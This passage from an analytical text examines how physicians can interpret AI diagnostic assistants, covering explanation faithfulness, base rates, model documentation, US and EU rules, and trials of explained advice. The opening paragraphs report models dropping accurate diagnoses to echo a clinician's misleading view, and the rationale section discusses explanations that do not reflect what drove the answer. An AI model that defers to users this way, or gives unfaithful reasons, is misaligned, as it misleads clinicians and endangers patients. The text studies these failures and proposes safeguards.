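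The simplest precaution is for the clinician to get the model's answer before telling it what she thinks, which Lopez and colleagues recommend for models that are easily swayed. The interface can keep that first answer visible so that she notices any later change. If she has already given her view, it helps to add that she is unsure of it. In tests on three models, adding this recovered most or all of the diagnostic accuracy lost to the misleading list, and the models still benefited from the expert's list. However, the added statement did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous steps.

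Nearly all the clinicians in these experiments were simulated, and their arguments were short and polished. The researchers did find similar copying when GPT-4o received lists that 28 real clinicians had written for an earlier study. They didn't measure how the models' replies affected anyone's decisions.

### Does the cited study support the answer?

A physician can read a cited source to check whether it supports the model's claim. She needs to do this because the source may not support the claim, even when the model links to it.

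Even if a cited study does show that ST depression on a treadmill test makes coronary disease more likely, it may have played no part in the model's diagnosis. Some systems search the literature first and give the results to the model, so the study could have influenced the diagnosis. Others can find a suitable study after the model has answered. The reader sees the same link in both cases. A developer can test the first kind of system by removing the study, or replacing it with one that reaches the opposite conclusion, and running the case again. If the model still suggests coronary disease just as often, the diagnosis didn't depend on the study.

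A sound reference also supports only the general statement, which may not apply to a particular patient. If the study of ST depression excluded people on digoxin, which this man takes, it provides little evidence about him, however accurately the model quoted it.

### Using a rationale that may be unfaithful

Xu and colleagues call reasoning "decorative" if it doesn't drive the answer, and point out that such reasoning can still help a reader check the answer. In the man's case, the model's explanations for coronary disease cited the ST depression and left out the digoxin. When the model switched to chest wall pain because of the colleague, five explanations mentioned the drug. Those five were unfaithful, but they were the ones that would have led the physician to check his tablets. Without knowing why the model mentioned digoxin, she can confirm that he takes it and that it can lower the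 ST segment, and then choose a test that doesn't depend on the ST segment.

She has to treat the rationale as a list of claims to check, and even true claims can support a wrong conclusion. If the colleague is mistaken and the man's arteries have narrowed, the same accurate remark about digoxin could persuade her to send him home. Asking the model for the best case against its own answer would give her more to check, but that text would be no more faithful than the first. Trials are needed to find out whether physicians diagnose better with such rationales, since a test of faithfulness doesn't measure that.

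## What must a physician know about the system to interpret its answers?

To judge how far to believe a recommendation, a physician also needs to know which patients the developers trained and tested the assistant on, and how common the disease is where she works. An explanation that only lists the patient's findings doesn't include this information, so she can check every reason in it against her patient and still misjudge the recommendation.

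### The same explanation in two clinics

Suppose an assistant reports coronary disease as either present or absent. Its sensitivity is 90%, meaning it gives a positive result to 90% of the people who have the disease. Its specificity is also 90%, meaning it gives a negative result to 90% of the people who don't. A cardiology clinic and a general practice each use it on 1,000 patients with chest pain.

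| | Cardiology clinic | General practice |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 460 (46%) | 50 (5%) |
| Correct positive results | 414 | 45 |
| False alarms | 54 | 95 |
| Positive results that are right | 88% | 32% |
| Missed cases | 46 | 5 |
| Negative results that are wrong | 9% | 0.6% |

The share of positive results that are right is the positive predictive value (PPV). If $p$ is the proportion of patients with the disease, then:

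$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times p}{\text{sensitivity} \times p + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - p)}$$

The explanation for the 58-year-old could be identical in both places, because the software calculates attributions from the model, his data and a fixed comparison group. It would list the ST depression, his age and his chest pain with the same numbers. The physician at the cardiology clinic would be right to take the result seriously, but at the general practice two out of three patients with a positive result don't have the disease, and many of their explanations would look just as sensible.

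The same problem affects a probability. The man's 80% is the same as odds of 4 to 1. If 46% of the patients in the training data had the disease, the odds before the model considered his findings were 0.46/0.54, or 0.85. In the general practice they are 0.05/0.95, or 0.053. The physician can correct for the difference:

$$\text{corrected odds} = 4 \times \frac{0.053}{0.85} \approx 0.25$$

Odds of 0.25 correspond to a probability of about 20%. This correction assumes that ST depression is equally informative in both clinics, which may be wrong because patients who reach a cardiologist tend to have more advanced disease. Testing the assistant on patients from the physician's own clinic would be better. But the correction shows how large the error could be, and she can't make the correction unless someone tells her about the 46%.

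### What the documentation should contain

Each item in the table prevents a misreading that the explanation itself would not reveal.

| Item | What to include | Misreading it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Intended patients and use | Who the assistant is for, and which decision it supports | Using the 80% for a man who already has a stent, or to choose his treatment |
| Training population | Numbers, hospitals, dates, exclusions and the share with the disease | Taking the 80% at face value in a general practice |
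| Performance by subgroup and site | Sensitivity and specificity for each, with the number of patients | Assuming that the overall accuracy holds for people on digoxin |
| Calibration | How many patients with scores near 80% had the disease | Treating a score that only ranks patients as a probability |
| Definitions and timing of inputs | How and when staff measured each value | Entering ST depression from recovery when the model learned from values at peak exercise |
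| Known failures | When the assistant tends to be wrong, and what to do instead | Feeling reassured by real ST depression that a drug has caused |
| Version changes | What changed, when, and the effect on performance | Blaming the man's arteries for a rise from 70% to 80% that came from an update |
| Instructions for the explanation function | The method, the comparison group, any tests of faithfulness, and questions it can't answer | Reading an attribution of 0.30 as the fall in risk without the finding |

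A physician must know which patients and decisions the system was designed for. *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Mingels et al., 2026) describes INFLUENCE, a tool that estimates the risk of breast cancer returning in patients who have completed curative treatment. When researchers applied it to decisions about first treatment, it led to inadequate recommendations. An explanation would probably not have exposed the mistake, because many of the same tumour features matter in both uses.

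Performance by subgroup matters because an assistant with good overall accuracy can still do poorly in one group. For example, if 50 of 1,000 test patients take digoxin, an assistant that is right about only half of them and 92% of the others is still about 90% accurate overall. The number of patients tested in each subgroup matters too. If the assistant is right about 18 of 20 patients on digoxin, its measured accuracy is 90%, but its true accuracy in that group could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 99%.

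Results by site could have shown that the assistant relied on the referring clinic. Its accuracy would probably drop at a hospital that receives no patients from that clinic, though its explanations there might still list ST depression.

Calibration is how well the predicted probabilities match what happens to patients. Developers often focus on a different measure, the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Halving every score would turn an 80% prediction into 40% but leave the AUC unchanged, because the patients would stay in the same order. A high AUC is therefore not evidence that 80% of the patients given an 80% prediction have the disease.

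The timing of inputs can make even a faithful explanation misleading. Suppose the training records listed the drugs each patient was taking on leaving hospital. Many people with coronary disease would have left with nitroglycerin, so the model would learn to lower the probability of disease for anyone without it. Nobody has prescribed it for the 58-year-old, because he has no diagnosis yet. The screen would accurately show that the absence of nitroglycerin lowered his probability. The physician could learn only from the documentation that the drug lists were recorded at discharge, which makes this reason worthless before a diagnosis.

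### Model Facts and what clinicians wanted from it

In 2020, Sendak and colleagues proposed Model Facts, a short label for clinicians. It combined the Model Card, a one- or two-page summary devised at Google in which developers describe a model's training data, intended uses and performance, with the drug fact box, which presents a medicine's benefits and risks in an understandable form. Mingels and colleagues write that the label was meant to help clinicians know "how, when, how not, and when not to use model output", on which a Model Card gives little guidance.

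In 2024, Mingels and colleagues showed eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands descriptions of the same model in three formats. These were a Model Card, a Model Facts label, and TRIPOD-AI, a checklist for reporting prediction models in journal articles. Participants liked the Model Card least and the first page of Model Facts most. One clinician would use Model Facts when applying a model in the clinic and TRIPOD-AI for background.

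Participants liked the Model Facts format most, but the example lacked the number of patients, the inclusion and exclusion criteria, and the class imbalance, all of which they considered essential. Class imbalance is the developers' term for unequal numbers of patients in different categories, such as those with and without a disease. A physician needs this figure, 46% in the two-clinic example, to interpret a positive result.

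Clinicians mainly wanted to compare their own patient with the patients in the training data. One asked whether a model trained only on patients with stage N1 cancer, a measure of spread to the lymph nodes, would also work for a patient at stage N2. Another wanted to know how many patients the training data included, to estimate how good the model was. That number can be misleading, though, because a training set of 100,000 patients is little help with the man on the treadmill, who takes digoxin, if none of those patients took it.

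The clinicians had trouble interpreting performance figures. One pointed out that a model with an AUC of 0.88 could still be bad if its balance of sensitivity and specificity didn't suit the question. Another could work out what the measures meant each time, but not whether the values were good. Mingels and colleagues also cite an earlier study, by Frey and colleagues, in which participants did not understand the Model Facts label or its table of results. A sentence such as "at a clinic like yours, 32 of 100 patients with a positive result have the disease" would probably be more useful than these measures.

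The AI experts said that developers often fill in the limitations section too vaguely, partly because they lack the clinical background to judge which limitations are critical. Some suggested that the software should block predictions for patients outside its intended group. Clinicians disagreed about this. One argued that some people of 72 function better than their age suggests, so a clinician should decide. This is a good point about the patient, but if the developers tested nobody over 70, a physician who judges a man of 72 to be fit still doesn't know how the assistant performs at his age.

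Many clinicians also said they or their colleagues wouldn't have time to read up on a model. Participants therefore wanted the information inside the software, with a summary first and details on request, much like the explanations.

These interviews are evidence of what clinicians ask for, but they don't show whether that information prevents mistakes, because nobody used the documents to interpret a recommendation about a patient. Only eight of the 26 clinicians invited took part, and all eight worked in specialised hospitals. Participants saw the three formats in a fixed order and in different layouts (bullet points, prose and a table), so they may partly have been judging the layout.

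### Why detailed instructions did not produce good explanations

A hospital or regulator could respond by giving developers a detailed list of what to write. Nahar, Abba Omar and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works in *Policy alone is probably not the solution*. Their participants were graduate students on a course in software engineering and machine learning, and most had experience as data scientists or software engineers. They received a model that uses a photograph of the eye to grade diabetic retinopathy (retinal damage caused by diabetes) from 0 (none) to 4 (severe). In the scenario, nurses or volunteers would use it for screening in mobile clinics and patients' homes.

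Each participant spent about eight hours writing two kinds of explanation, one describing the system in general, like a handbook, and one explaining an individual result. The participants had attended lectures and a lab session on explanation methods but had no training in retinopathy or in talking to patients.

In the first experiment, 124 participants each worked under one of six policies. Three policies were a single sentence requiring plain-language documentation, notice that an automated system was in use, the name of the responsible organisation, and clear explanations of outcomes. The other three added a detailed list, including intended use, evidence of accuracy, limitations, personal data used, and a way to report harm. Each policy gave one of two purposes (effective collaboration between people and AI, or preserving people's dignity) or none.

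The differences between the six policies had little effect. Participants tended to report the model's accuracy under all of them, although only the detailed version required it. They rarely named the responsible organisation, although the single-sentence version required it. They seem to have written what came naturally and largely ignored whatever else their policy required.

Participants tended to present the output of their tools. Almost all the individual explanations (98%) marked areas of the eye photograph that had influenced the result, but almost half showed these images without describing what the marked areas meant. One participant printed the SHAP values for the top row of pixels as a list of numbers. Over half of the general explanations reported a confusion matrix (a table that counts each kind of right and wrong result) or similar technical measures. Some showed that accuracy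 differed between groups of patients but didn't warn nurses to take more care with the groups where it was lower.

A clear weakness of the first experiment is that participants' grades did not depend on following the policy. In a second experiment, Nahar and colleagues gave 70 more participants the detailed list and graded them on it. Compliance rose for most requirements, but only 20% reported which personal data the system used, and 47.1% explained how to report misuse or harm. The list also required language that an eighth grader, aged about 13 or 14, could read. Only four explanations passed a standard readability formula, and no participant wrote passing explanations of both kinds.

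Quality improved much less than compliance, and many solutions met the wording of a requirement without serving its purpose. The researchers judged that 88% of the solutions across both experiments required machine learning expertise to understand. Grading did help participants connect the general explanations to how people would use the device, because they had to think about harms and how to report them.

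More detail could not solve this problem because the list specified results without describing how to achieve them. For example, it required evidence that the documentation worked, but the participants had no access to nurses and so could not check whether nurses understood it. They were also poor judges of their own work, often claiming to have complied when they plainly had not. One participant objected that "Engineers should be spending more time working on actual systems than writing up documentation". Nahar and colleagues suggest teaching developers to interview users, write for a particular reader and revise after testing.

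The researchers, not nurses or patients, judged whether the explanations were understandable. They say their knowledge of retinopathy screening may have made them stricter than ordinary users. A medical company would probably have clinical staff and more than eight hours. The first experiment had 17 to 26 people under each policy, so it could have missed a small benefit of the longer version. Still, the results are a good reason to test documentation on physicians instead of only checking that every heading has text beneath it.

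One of the better explanations told the patient that the scan showed a serious condition, described how it could affect their sight, and advised urgent care from an eye specialist. It was useful because it answered the patient's likely next question.

### What developers must provide in the United States

The American exemption for software that lets a physician independently review its recommendations comes from the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which the FDA (2026) interprets in guidance reissued on 29 January. The exemption has three other conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as an ECG trace. It must use medical information about patients or from sources such as clinical studies, and it must support a professional's judgement without replacing or directing it.

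For the condition on independent review, the FDA recommends documentation that covers much of the table above. The developer should state the intended user and patients, identify the inputs and how to obtain them, and describe in plain language how the system was developed and tested. The description should let the physician assess whether the data represent her patients and whether performance is untested or highly variable in some groups. The output should include relevant facts about the patient and flag missing or unexpected values. In this guidance, the FDA also advises putting the most important information first, but it doesn't specifically ask for calibration or a history of model changes.

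One of the FDA's examples is software that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites and documented its purpose and intended users. It still fails the condition because the physician can't tell which information from the record it used, whether the developers tested it on separate data, how the cases were distributed, or which variables most influenced the recommendation. In the FDA's view, she needs documentation about the system as well as an explanation of the recommendation for each patient.

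The man's assistant may or may not count as a device, depending on what it does. It is a device if it analyses the ECG trace itself. It is also a device if it uses ST depression from a written report to identify patients who may be having a heart attack, because the decision is urgent and the physician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the assistant's answer. But the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules for some software that predicts future cardiovascular events from facts such as weight, smoking and blood pressure. An assistant that uses written findings to help the physician choose next month's test is closer to this example, though a single probability for one disease might still count as a specific diagnostic output. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA has not clarified when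 a decision is "time critical".

The guidance is not binding, and developers can meet the condition in other ways. Software that fails the condition becomes subject to FDA oversight as a device but isn't illegal for that reason, so the condition does not create a general duty to explain recommendations to physicians. An assistant that analyzes chest X-rays can't qualify for exemption from that oversight, however well it explains its output.

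A second set of rules has required documentation more directly, but that requirement is about to end. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies electronic health record software. According to ONC's *Decision support interventions*, a developer that supplies a predictive tool as part of a product certified for decision support must include "source attributes", which are facts about the tool such as its intended use, the data behind it and its performance. People often call these a model card.

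In December 2025, ONC proposed removing the requirement. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that the American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the requirement.

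Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) reports that the final rule appeared on 28 October 2026 and takes effect on 28 December. It removes all the source-attribute requirements, along with a requirement to manage the risks of predictive tools. After it takes effect, a hospital that wants source-attribute information will often have to ask for it in its contract. Developers may still have duties under FDA rules and anti-discrimination laws, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*.

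ONC's complaint about clinical utility is partly justified. The Dutch interviews, for example, don't show that physicians who receive such documentation make better decisions. But the arithmetic of the two clinics holds without that evidence. A physician can't correct the 80% unless she knows what share of the training patients had the disease, whether or not most of her colleagues would have looked it up.

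### What developers must provide in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives developers more direct duties. It classes an AI system as high-risk if the system is a regulated product that an outside body must assess, or a safety component of one. These products include many medical devices.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the deployer to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The deployer is the organisation or professional using the system, such as a hospital. The developer must supply instructions that cover the intended purpose, accuracy, foreseeable risks, planned changes and maintenance. Where appropriate, the instructions must also cover performance for particular groups, the input data or training data, and information that helps the deployer interpret the output. "Where applicable", they must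 describe the system's ability to explain its output, so the article does not require every assistant to provide explanations.

Article 14, on human oversight, requires the developer to design the system so that the person overseeing it can understand its capacities and limitations, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output correctly, and disregard or override that output. For the man on the treadmill, Article 13 should ensure that the hospital receives the facts about digoxin if they are known, and Article 14 should ensure that the physician can act on them. The hospital still has to pass the instructions on to her.

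Neither article applies to medical devices yet. The EU amended the Act in 2026 with the Digital Omnibus. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in the National Law Review, the amendment took effect on 27 July and moved the high-risk duties for AI in regulated products, including medical devices, to 2 August 2028. The duties for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as deciding which emergency patients to treat first, moved to 2 December 2027.

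### What patients can ask for

Articles 13 and 14 of the EU AI Act help the people who use a system, but they don't entitle a patient to an explanation of his own diagnosis. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that affect them. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, and he must consider it harmful to his health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision.

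Ankolekar's *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* describes the Act as a legal basis for patients to seek explanations of medical recommendations influenced by AI. Article 86 is narrower. It covers only the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, but most diagnostic assistants are high-risk because they are medical devices. A patient triaged by software in an emergency department could have this right, but the 58-year-old probably would not, even after August 2028.

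He might instead turn to the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law. Article 22 provides safeguards against significant decisions based solely on automated processing, and patients subject to such decisions can obtain meaningful information about the logic involved. But as Ankolekar notes, a clinician usually makes the final decision in medicine, so most clinical AI falls outside the article. The human oversight meant to protect the patient can therefore weaken his claim to an explanation. It also protects him less than intended if the physician simply accepted the 80%.

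Neither law specifies what a meaningful explanation for a patient would contain. Ankolekar suggests describing what the system recommends and for which decision, how confident it is in practical terms, its relevant limitations, and the alternatives. A clinic could check afterwards whether patients can answer questions about these points. In the general practice, the physician might tell the man that about 20 in 100 patients there with his result have narrowed arteries, that nobody tested the software on people who take digoxin, and that a different test could settle the question. She could not learn the first two facts from a list of the findings that produced the 80%.

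## Do explanations make physicians' diagnoses more accurate?

Explanations sometimes make diagnoses more accurate, but the gains over similar advice without them are small, and most could have another cause. In a randomised study of radiologists, step-by-step rationales raised accuracy by about seven percentage points, but the advice in that group was also right slightly more often. Overall accuracy alone can also mislead, because an explanation can raise it while making physicians worse at catching the assistant's mistakes.

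### Two rates behind one accuracy figure

Suppose a physician and an assistant each decide whether 100 patients with chest pain have coronary disease. The physician records her own diagnosis, sees the assistant's, and then gives a final one. Her first diagnosis differs from the assistant's for 40 patients. The assistant is right about 30 of them, and she is right about the other 10.

The adoption rate is how often a physician who was wrong adopts correct advice. The resistance rate is how often a physician who was right resists wrong advice. Appropriate reliance requires both to be high.

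| | Prediction only | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Adopts correct advice | 18 of 30 (60%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Resists wrong advice | 6 of 10 (60%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| Correct final diagnoses | 24 of 40 | 28 of 40 |

With the explanation, she diagnoses four more cases correctly. But she now accepts six of the ten wrong recommendations, up from four, so she has become worse at catching errors. If she copied the assistant every time, she would do even better, getting 30 of the 40 right. A study that reports only accuracy therefore can't show whether a physician checks advice well or copies a good assistant.

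The same explanation could do harm at another hospital. Suppose the assistant is less accurate there, so that she is wrong and it is right about 10 patients, and the reverse is true of 30. With the same rates as before, her correct diagnoses fall from 24 to 20. In general, the change in accuracy is

$$\Delta\text{accuracy} = w\,\Delta A + r\,\Delta R$$

where $w$ is the share of all patients for whom she is wrong and the assistant is right, $r$ is the share for whom the reverse is true, and $\Delta A$ and $\Delta R$ are the changes in the adoption and resistance rates. At the first hospital this gives 0.30 × 0.20 − 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.04, or four more correct diagnoses per 100 patients. The formula leaves out the patients they agreed about, although a strange explanation might make her reconsider one of those too. It also counts every error equally, whereas sending home a man with narrowed arteries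 is usually worse than ordering a test he didn't need.

A similar pattern appeared in the loan experiment by He and colleagues, where explanations lowered the resistance rate without significantly changing accuracy.

Researchers can calculate the two rates only if participants commit to a diagnosis before they see the advice, and this order may make the advice less useful. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which suggestions improved diagnoses if they came before physicians had formed a hypothesis, but helped very little afterwards. A study that records first answers may therefore underestimate how much the advice could help a physician who sees it straight away.

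Comparing physicians who receive explained advice with physicians who have no assistant measures the combined effect of the advice and the explanation. To isolate the effect of the explanation, a study needs a comparison group that sees the assistant's predictions without explanations.

### Step-by-step rationales for radiologists

Spitzer and colleagues recruited 101 US radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each diagnosed the same 20 cases from an image quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case had a short description and one or two CT or MRI scans, and participants typed their diagnoses instead of choosing from a list. The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to work alone or to see one of three kinds of advice, which GPT-4 had generated from the same text and images.

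Spitzer and colleagues used a different prompt for each kind. They used "Diagnose the patient" to get a single diagnosis. For the other two, they asked GPT-4 either to list and explain several diagnoses or to diagnose the patient and explain step by step.

| Advice | Radiologists | How often GPT-4 was right | Gain in radiologists' accuracy over no assistance (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
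| Diagnosis alone | 24 | 75% | 5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) |
| List of five diagnoses | 30 | 65% for the top diagnosis, 80% for the whole list | 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) |
| Step-by-step rationale | 23 | 80% | 12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) |

The step-by-step group also beat the group that saw only a diagnosis by 7.2 points, or about one and a half more correct diagnoses out of 20. The confidence interval runs from 0.3 to 14.2 points, so the true advantage could be negligible or about twice the estimate.

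GPT-4 often gave the diagnosis-alone group brief reasons without being asked, so the experiment compares a long explanation with a short one or none. In the example that Spitzer and colleagues print, a 59-year-old woman has a mass in one eye, which has been blind for years, and masses in her liver. The short answer connects both findings to a cancer that has spread, probably from the eye. The longer, step-by-step answer reaches a similar conclusion but also lists "Pathological Confirmation" among its reasons. The case says that surgeons removed the eye to relieve her symptoms and obtain tissue, but not what the tissue showed. On average, the short answers had 63 words and the step-by-step answers had 189.

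#### Did the rationales help radiologists catch errors?

Spitzer and colleagues think the rationales worked because radiologists could follow the reasoning and judge whether to accept the diagnosis. But some of the advantage could have come from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and in 15 when it gave only a diagnosis. If it otherwise got the same cases right, the extra correct case could account for up to 5 of the 7.2 percentage points.

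The researchers checked this in two ways and got different results. In one, they adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right, and the step-by-step group's odds of a correct diagnosis were still about 1.7 times those of the diagnosis-alone group. This supports their interpretation, although the adjustment doesn't account for some cases being harder than others.

Spitzer and colleagues also separately analyzed the cases in which the diagnosis and explanation were right in all three formats or wrong in all three. In these cases, the step-by-step rationales had no significant advantage. Radiologists with rationales were right 94.0% of the time, compared with 95.8% for those with lists and apparently 89.6% for those with a diagnosis alone (the article also gives 77.6% for the diagnosis-alone group, but that is the figure for radiologists without assistance). They point out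 that this analysis excludes the cases in which advice made the most difference. Judging from the percentages and group sizes, only eight cases seem to have qualified, so the analysis could easily have missed a real benefit.

The best evidence about their interpretation is how often radiologists' diagnoses matched GPT-4's when GPT-4 was right and when it was wrong.

| GPT-4's output | Diagnosis alone | List (top diagnosis) | Step-by-step rationale |
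|---|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis, right explanation | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Right diagnosis, wrong explanation | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Wrong diagnosis, right explanation | 25.0% | 63.3% | No such cases |
| Wrong diagnosis, wrong explanation | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about equally often with the step-by-step rationale (30.4%) and with a diagnosis alone (30.6%), which suggests that reading the steps did not help them catch errors. Spitzer and colleagues describe the step-by-step group as more selective, but they are comparing it with the group that saw lists.

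The rationale and the diagnosis alone differ most clearly in cases where GPT-4 had the right diagnosis but explained it wrongly. Radiologists agreed with GPT-4 94.0% of the time after reading a flawed rationale, slightly more often than after reading a sound one, so it seems unlikely that they were checking the steps. A simpler possibility is that a long, orderly argument persuades people and that GPT-4 was usually right.

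These percentages are rough, because GPT-4 was wrong in only four cases with the step-by-step prompt and five with the plain one, and they weren't all the same cases. A radiologist who would have reached the same diagnosis alone also counts as following the advice, so agreement doesn't show influence. The participants gave only one diagnosis per case, so the adoption and resistance rates can't be calculated from this study.

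Length may have mattered too. When the researchers adjusted for decision time and for the length of the advice and of the radiologists' answers, the gain over no assistance fell from 12.2 to 4.6 points, and the advantage over a diagnosis alone fell to 2.5. But a step-by-step explanation is bound to be longer than a bare diagnosis, so this adjustment may remove part of the explanation's effect.

The study is reasonable evidence that asking GPT-4 to explain step by step led radiologists to better diagnoses than asking it only for a diagnosis. It is weak evidence that the explanation itself was responsible, and it doesn't show that radiologists became better at catching errors. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of the four groups, so a radiologist who copied every answer would have done better than average. The study used a February 2024 version of GPT-4, and newer models may make fewer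 mistakes or mistakes that are harder to spot.

#### Why lists did worse

In this experiment, radiologists given lists of possible diagnoses were 9.7 points less accurate than those given step-by-step rationales, although the correct diagnosis was available equally often. It was on the list in 16 of the 20 cases, ranked first in 13 and second in three. The lists led to lower accuracy even though they seem like a good way to help a physician who wants to know why the diagnosis isn't something else.

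When the top diagnosis was wrong, radiologists still gave it as their answer in 63.3% to 80.0% of assessments. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five options looks complete, so physicians stop looking for others. They cite older research in which people tended to overlook causes missing from fault trees, which are diagrams of the possible causes of a failure.

The case of the woman with the eye mass shows how this could happen. She had a melanoma, but the list in the published example ranked metastatic carcinoma, a different type of cancer, first as the "Best Fit", and none of the four other diagnoses was melanoma. A radiologist could read all five explanations, find the first the most convincing, and never consider melanoma.

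Part of the difference may come from the cases. The top diagnosis was wrong in seven cases with the lists and four with the step-by-step rationale, and some of the additional mistakes may have been especially plausible. The lists also ranked the diagnoses, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen with an unranked list or a direct comparison of only two diagnoses.

### Named features on skin lesions

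Explanations might work better when they use the physician's own vocabulary. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, tested software that names the visual features dermatologists use to recognise melanoma and outlines where it found them. Each of 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 magnified images of skin lesions, half melanomas and half harmless moles, while a webcam or a dedicated device tracked their eyes. They first saw each image with only the software's diagnosis, then at least two weeks later saw it again with both the diagnosis and an explanation.

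The dermatologists' average accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%. The gain was statistically significant but amounted to only about one more correct diagnosis for every two dermatologists. Accuracy improved for 34, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22. More experienced dermatologists did not benefit more or less than others.

This study has a true prediction-only condition, but the explanations always came in the second session. By then the dermatologists had practised the task and seen every image once. Chanda and colleagues didn't tell them the images were the same, and they cite research showing that radiologists are poor at recognising images they have seen before. Memory is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gain, but this doesn't rule out practice. To control for practice, half the participants should have seen the explanations first.

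A second possibility is that the dermatologists followed the software more often. In the 753 readings that the researchers used to analyse eye movements, dermatologists disagreed with the software 109 times without explanations and 95 times with them. In testing, the software was right 86.5% of the time, with melanomas and moles counted equally, so it was probably more accurate than the average participant. Agreeing with it more often would then improve the dermatologists' accuracy even if they didn't check its answers.

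The eye tracking showed that dermatologists' eyes stopped at more points when they disagreed with the software. With explanations, the average was 22.7 points when they disagreed and 16.7 when they agreed. The difference was similar without explanations, at 19.6 compared with 14.2. Eye tracking can't show whether they were checking the explanation or looking for reasons to keep their own diagnosis.

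Separate results for the two groups are less certain. The 51 dermatologists who used a webcam improved from 77.8% to 81.0%. The 25 who took part on site, under more controlled conditions, improved from 84.0% to 86.3%, which was not statistically significant. The two gains are similar in size, so the smaller group may have had too few people for its gain to reach significance. An earlier study by the same team found a small, non-significant gain. That study showed dermatologists every explanation the software produced, including those with low confidence, whereas the 2025 study showed only the one with the highest confidence.

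### A saliency map on brain scans

A saliency map, which has no named features, did little to make neurosurgeons more accurate. In *Evaluating the clinical utility of artificial intelligence assistance and its explanation* (2024), Jin, Fatehi and colleagues asked 35 neurosurgeons to grade gliomas, a type of brain tumour, on 25 MRI scans. The neurosurgeons graded each scan without help, then with a model's prediction, and then with the prediction and a saliency map.

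Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) report in their systematic review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, that accuracy rose from 82.5% without help to 87.7% with the prediction and 88.5% with the map. The increase from 87.7% to 88.5%, about seven more correct gradings out of 875, was not statistically significant. They also report that 31% of the changes neurosurgeons made in response to the explanation were incorrect.

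The map could add little when the model was correct, because after seeing the model's predictions the neurosurgeons were already about as accurate as its reported 88.0%. To do much better, they would have had to recognise the model's mistakes, and the maps in the chest X-ray study by Chapagai and colleagues were little help with that.

Similarly, in a smaller study in the review, 16 orthopaedists did not improve when they saw saliency maps in addition to predictions. These findings fit the idea that named features are more useful than coloured areas, but the dermatology study doesn't confirm it, because it used a different task and its gain of 2.8 points could have come from practice.

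### Trust and acceptance are different outcomes

Many studies ask physicians whether they trust or like an explanation, but their answers can differ widely between formats that produce equally good diagnoses. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 22 general practitioners each diagnose lung disease in 40 patients with a conversational assistant. The assistant explained its suggestions with a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or highlighted text, and the researchers varied how often the suggestions were wrong.

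| Format | Correct diagnoses | Average time | Trust, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 97.3% | 93 seconds | 4.05 |
| Table | 96.8% | 88 seconds | 3.02 |
| Highlighted text | 96.4% | 92 seconds | 4.17 |
| Flowchart | 95.5% | 106 seconds | 3.53 |

Participants trusted highlighted text most, and eight chose it as their favourite, more than chose any other format. They trusted the table least, but they made at least as many correct diagnoses with it as with highlighted text and took slightly less time. The differences in accuracy were not significant, and the best and worst formats differed by only about four correct diagnoses out of 220.

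Chu and colleagues had predicted that decision trees would be the most trusted format and highlighted text the least trusted. Participants said they liked the highlighted text because it was familiar and kept the whole case in view. These are good reasons to choose a format, but they are about reading comfort and don't show that the format improves decisions.

Participants chose from three possible diagnoses and were right more than 95% of the time with every format, so the experiment could hardly have found a difference in accuracy. It also had no prediction-only condition, so it couldn't test whether any of the explanations helped. The flowchart slowed physicians down by about 18 seconds per patient compared with the table.

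Physicians can also give similar ratings to kinds of advice that lead to different results. Radiologists in the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues rated all three kinds of advice about equally helpful, but those given step-by-step rationales were 9.7 points more accurate than those given lists. A hospital that used a survey to choose between these two formats would have found little difference.

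Some researchers instead measure acceptance, which is how far people move towards the advice. In Panigutti and colleagues' experiment, healthcare workers moved 0.33 of the way with an explanation and 0.12 without one. Suppose the physician treating the 58-year-old first puts his chance of coronary disease at 30% and then sees the assistant's 80%. If she responds like those participants, she moves to 36% without an explanation and to about 47% with one. The larger move is an improvement if his arteries have narrowed, but if they are clear and digoxin caused the ST depression, the explanation has pushed her further from the truth. Because acceptance is the same in both cases, it doesn't show whether the explanation made her more accurate.

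Physicians' ratings of their own understanding are not a reliable substitute either. Ud Din and colleagues describe a study in which 27 ophthalmologists often understood an assistant's explanations less well than they thought.

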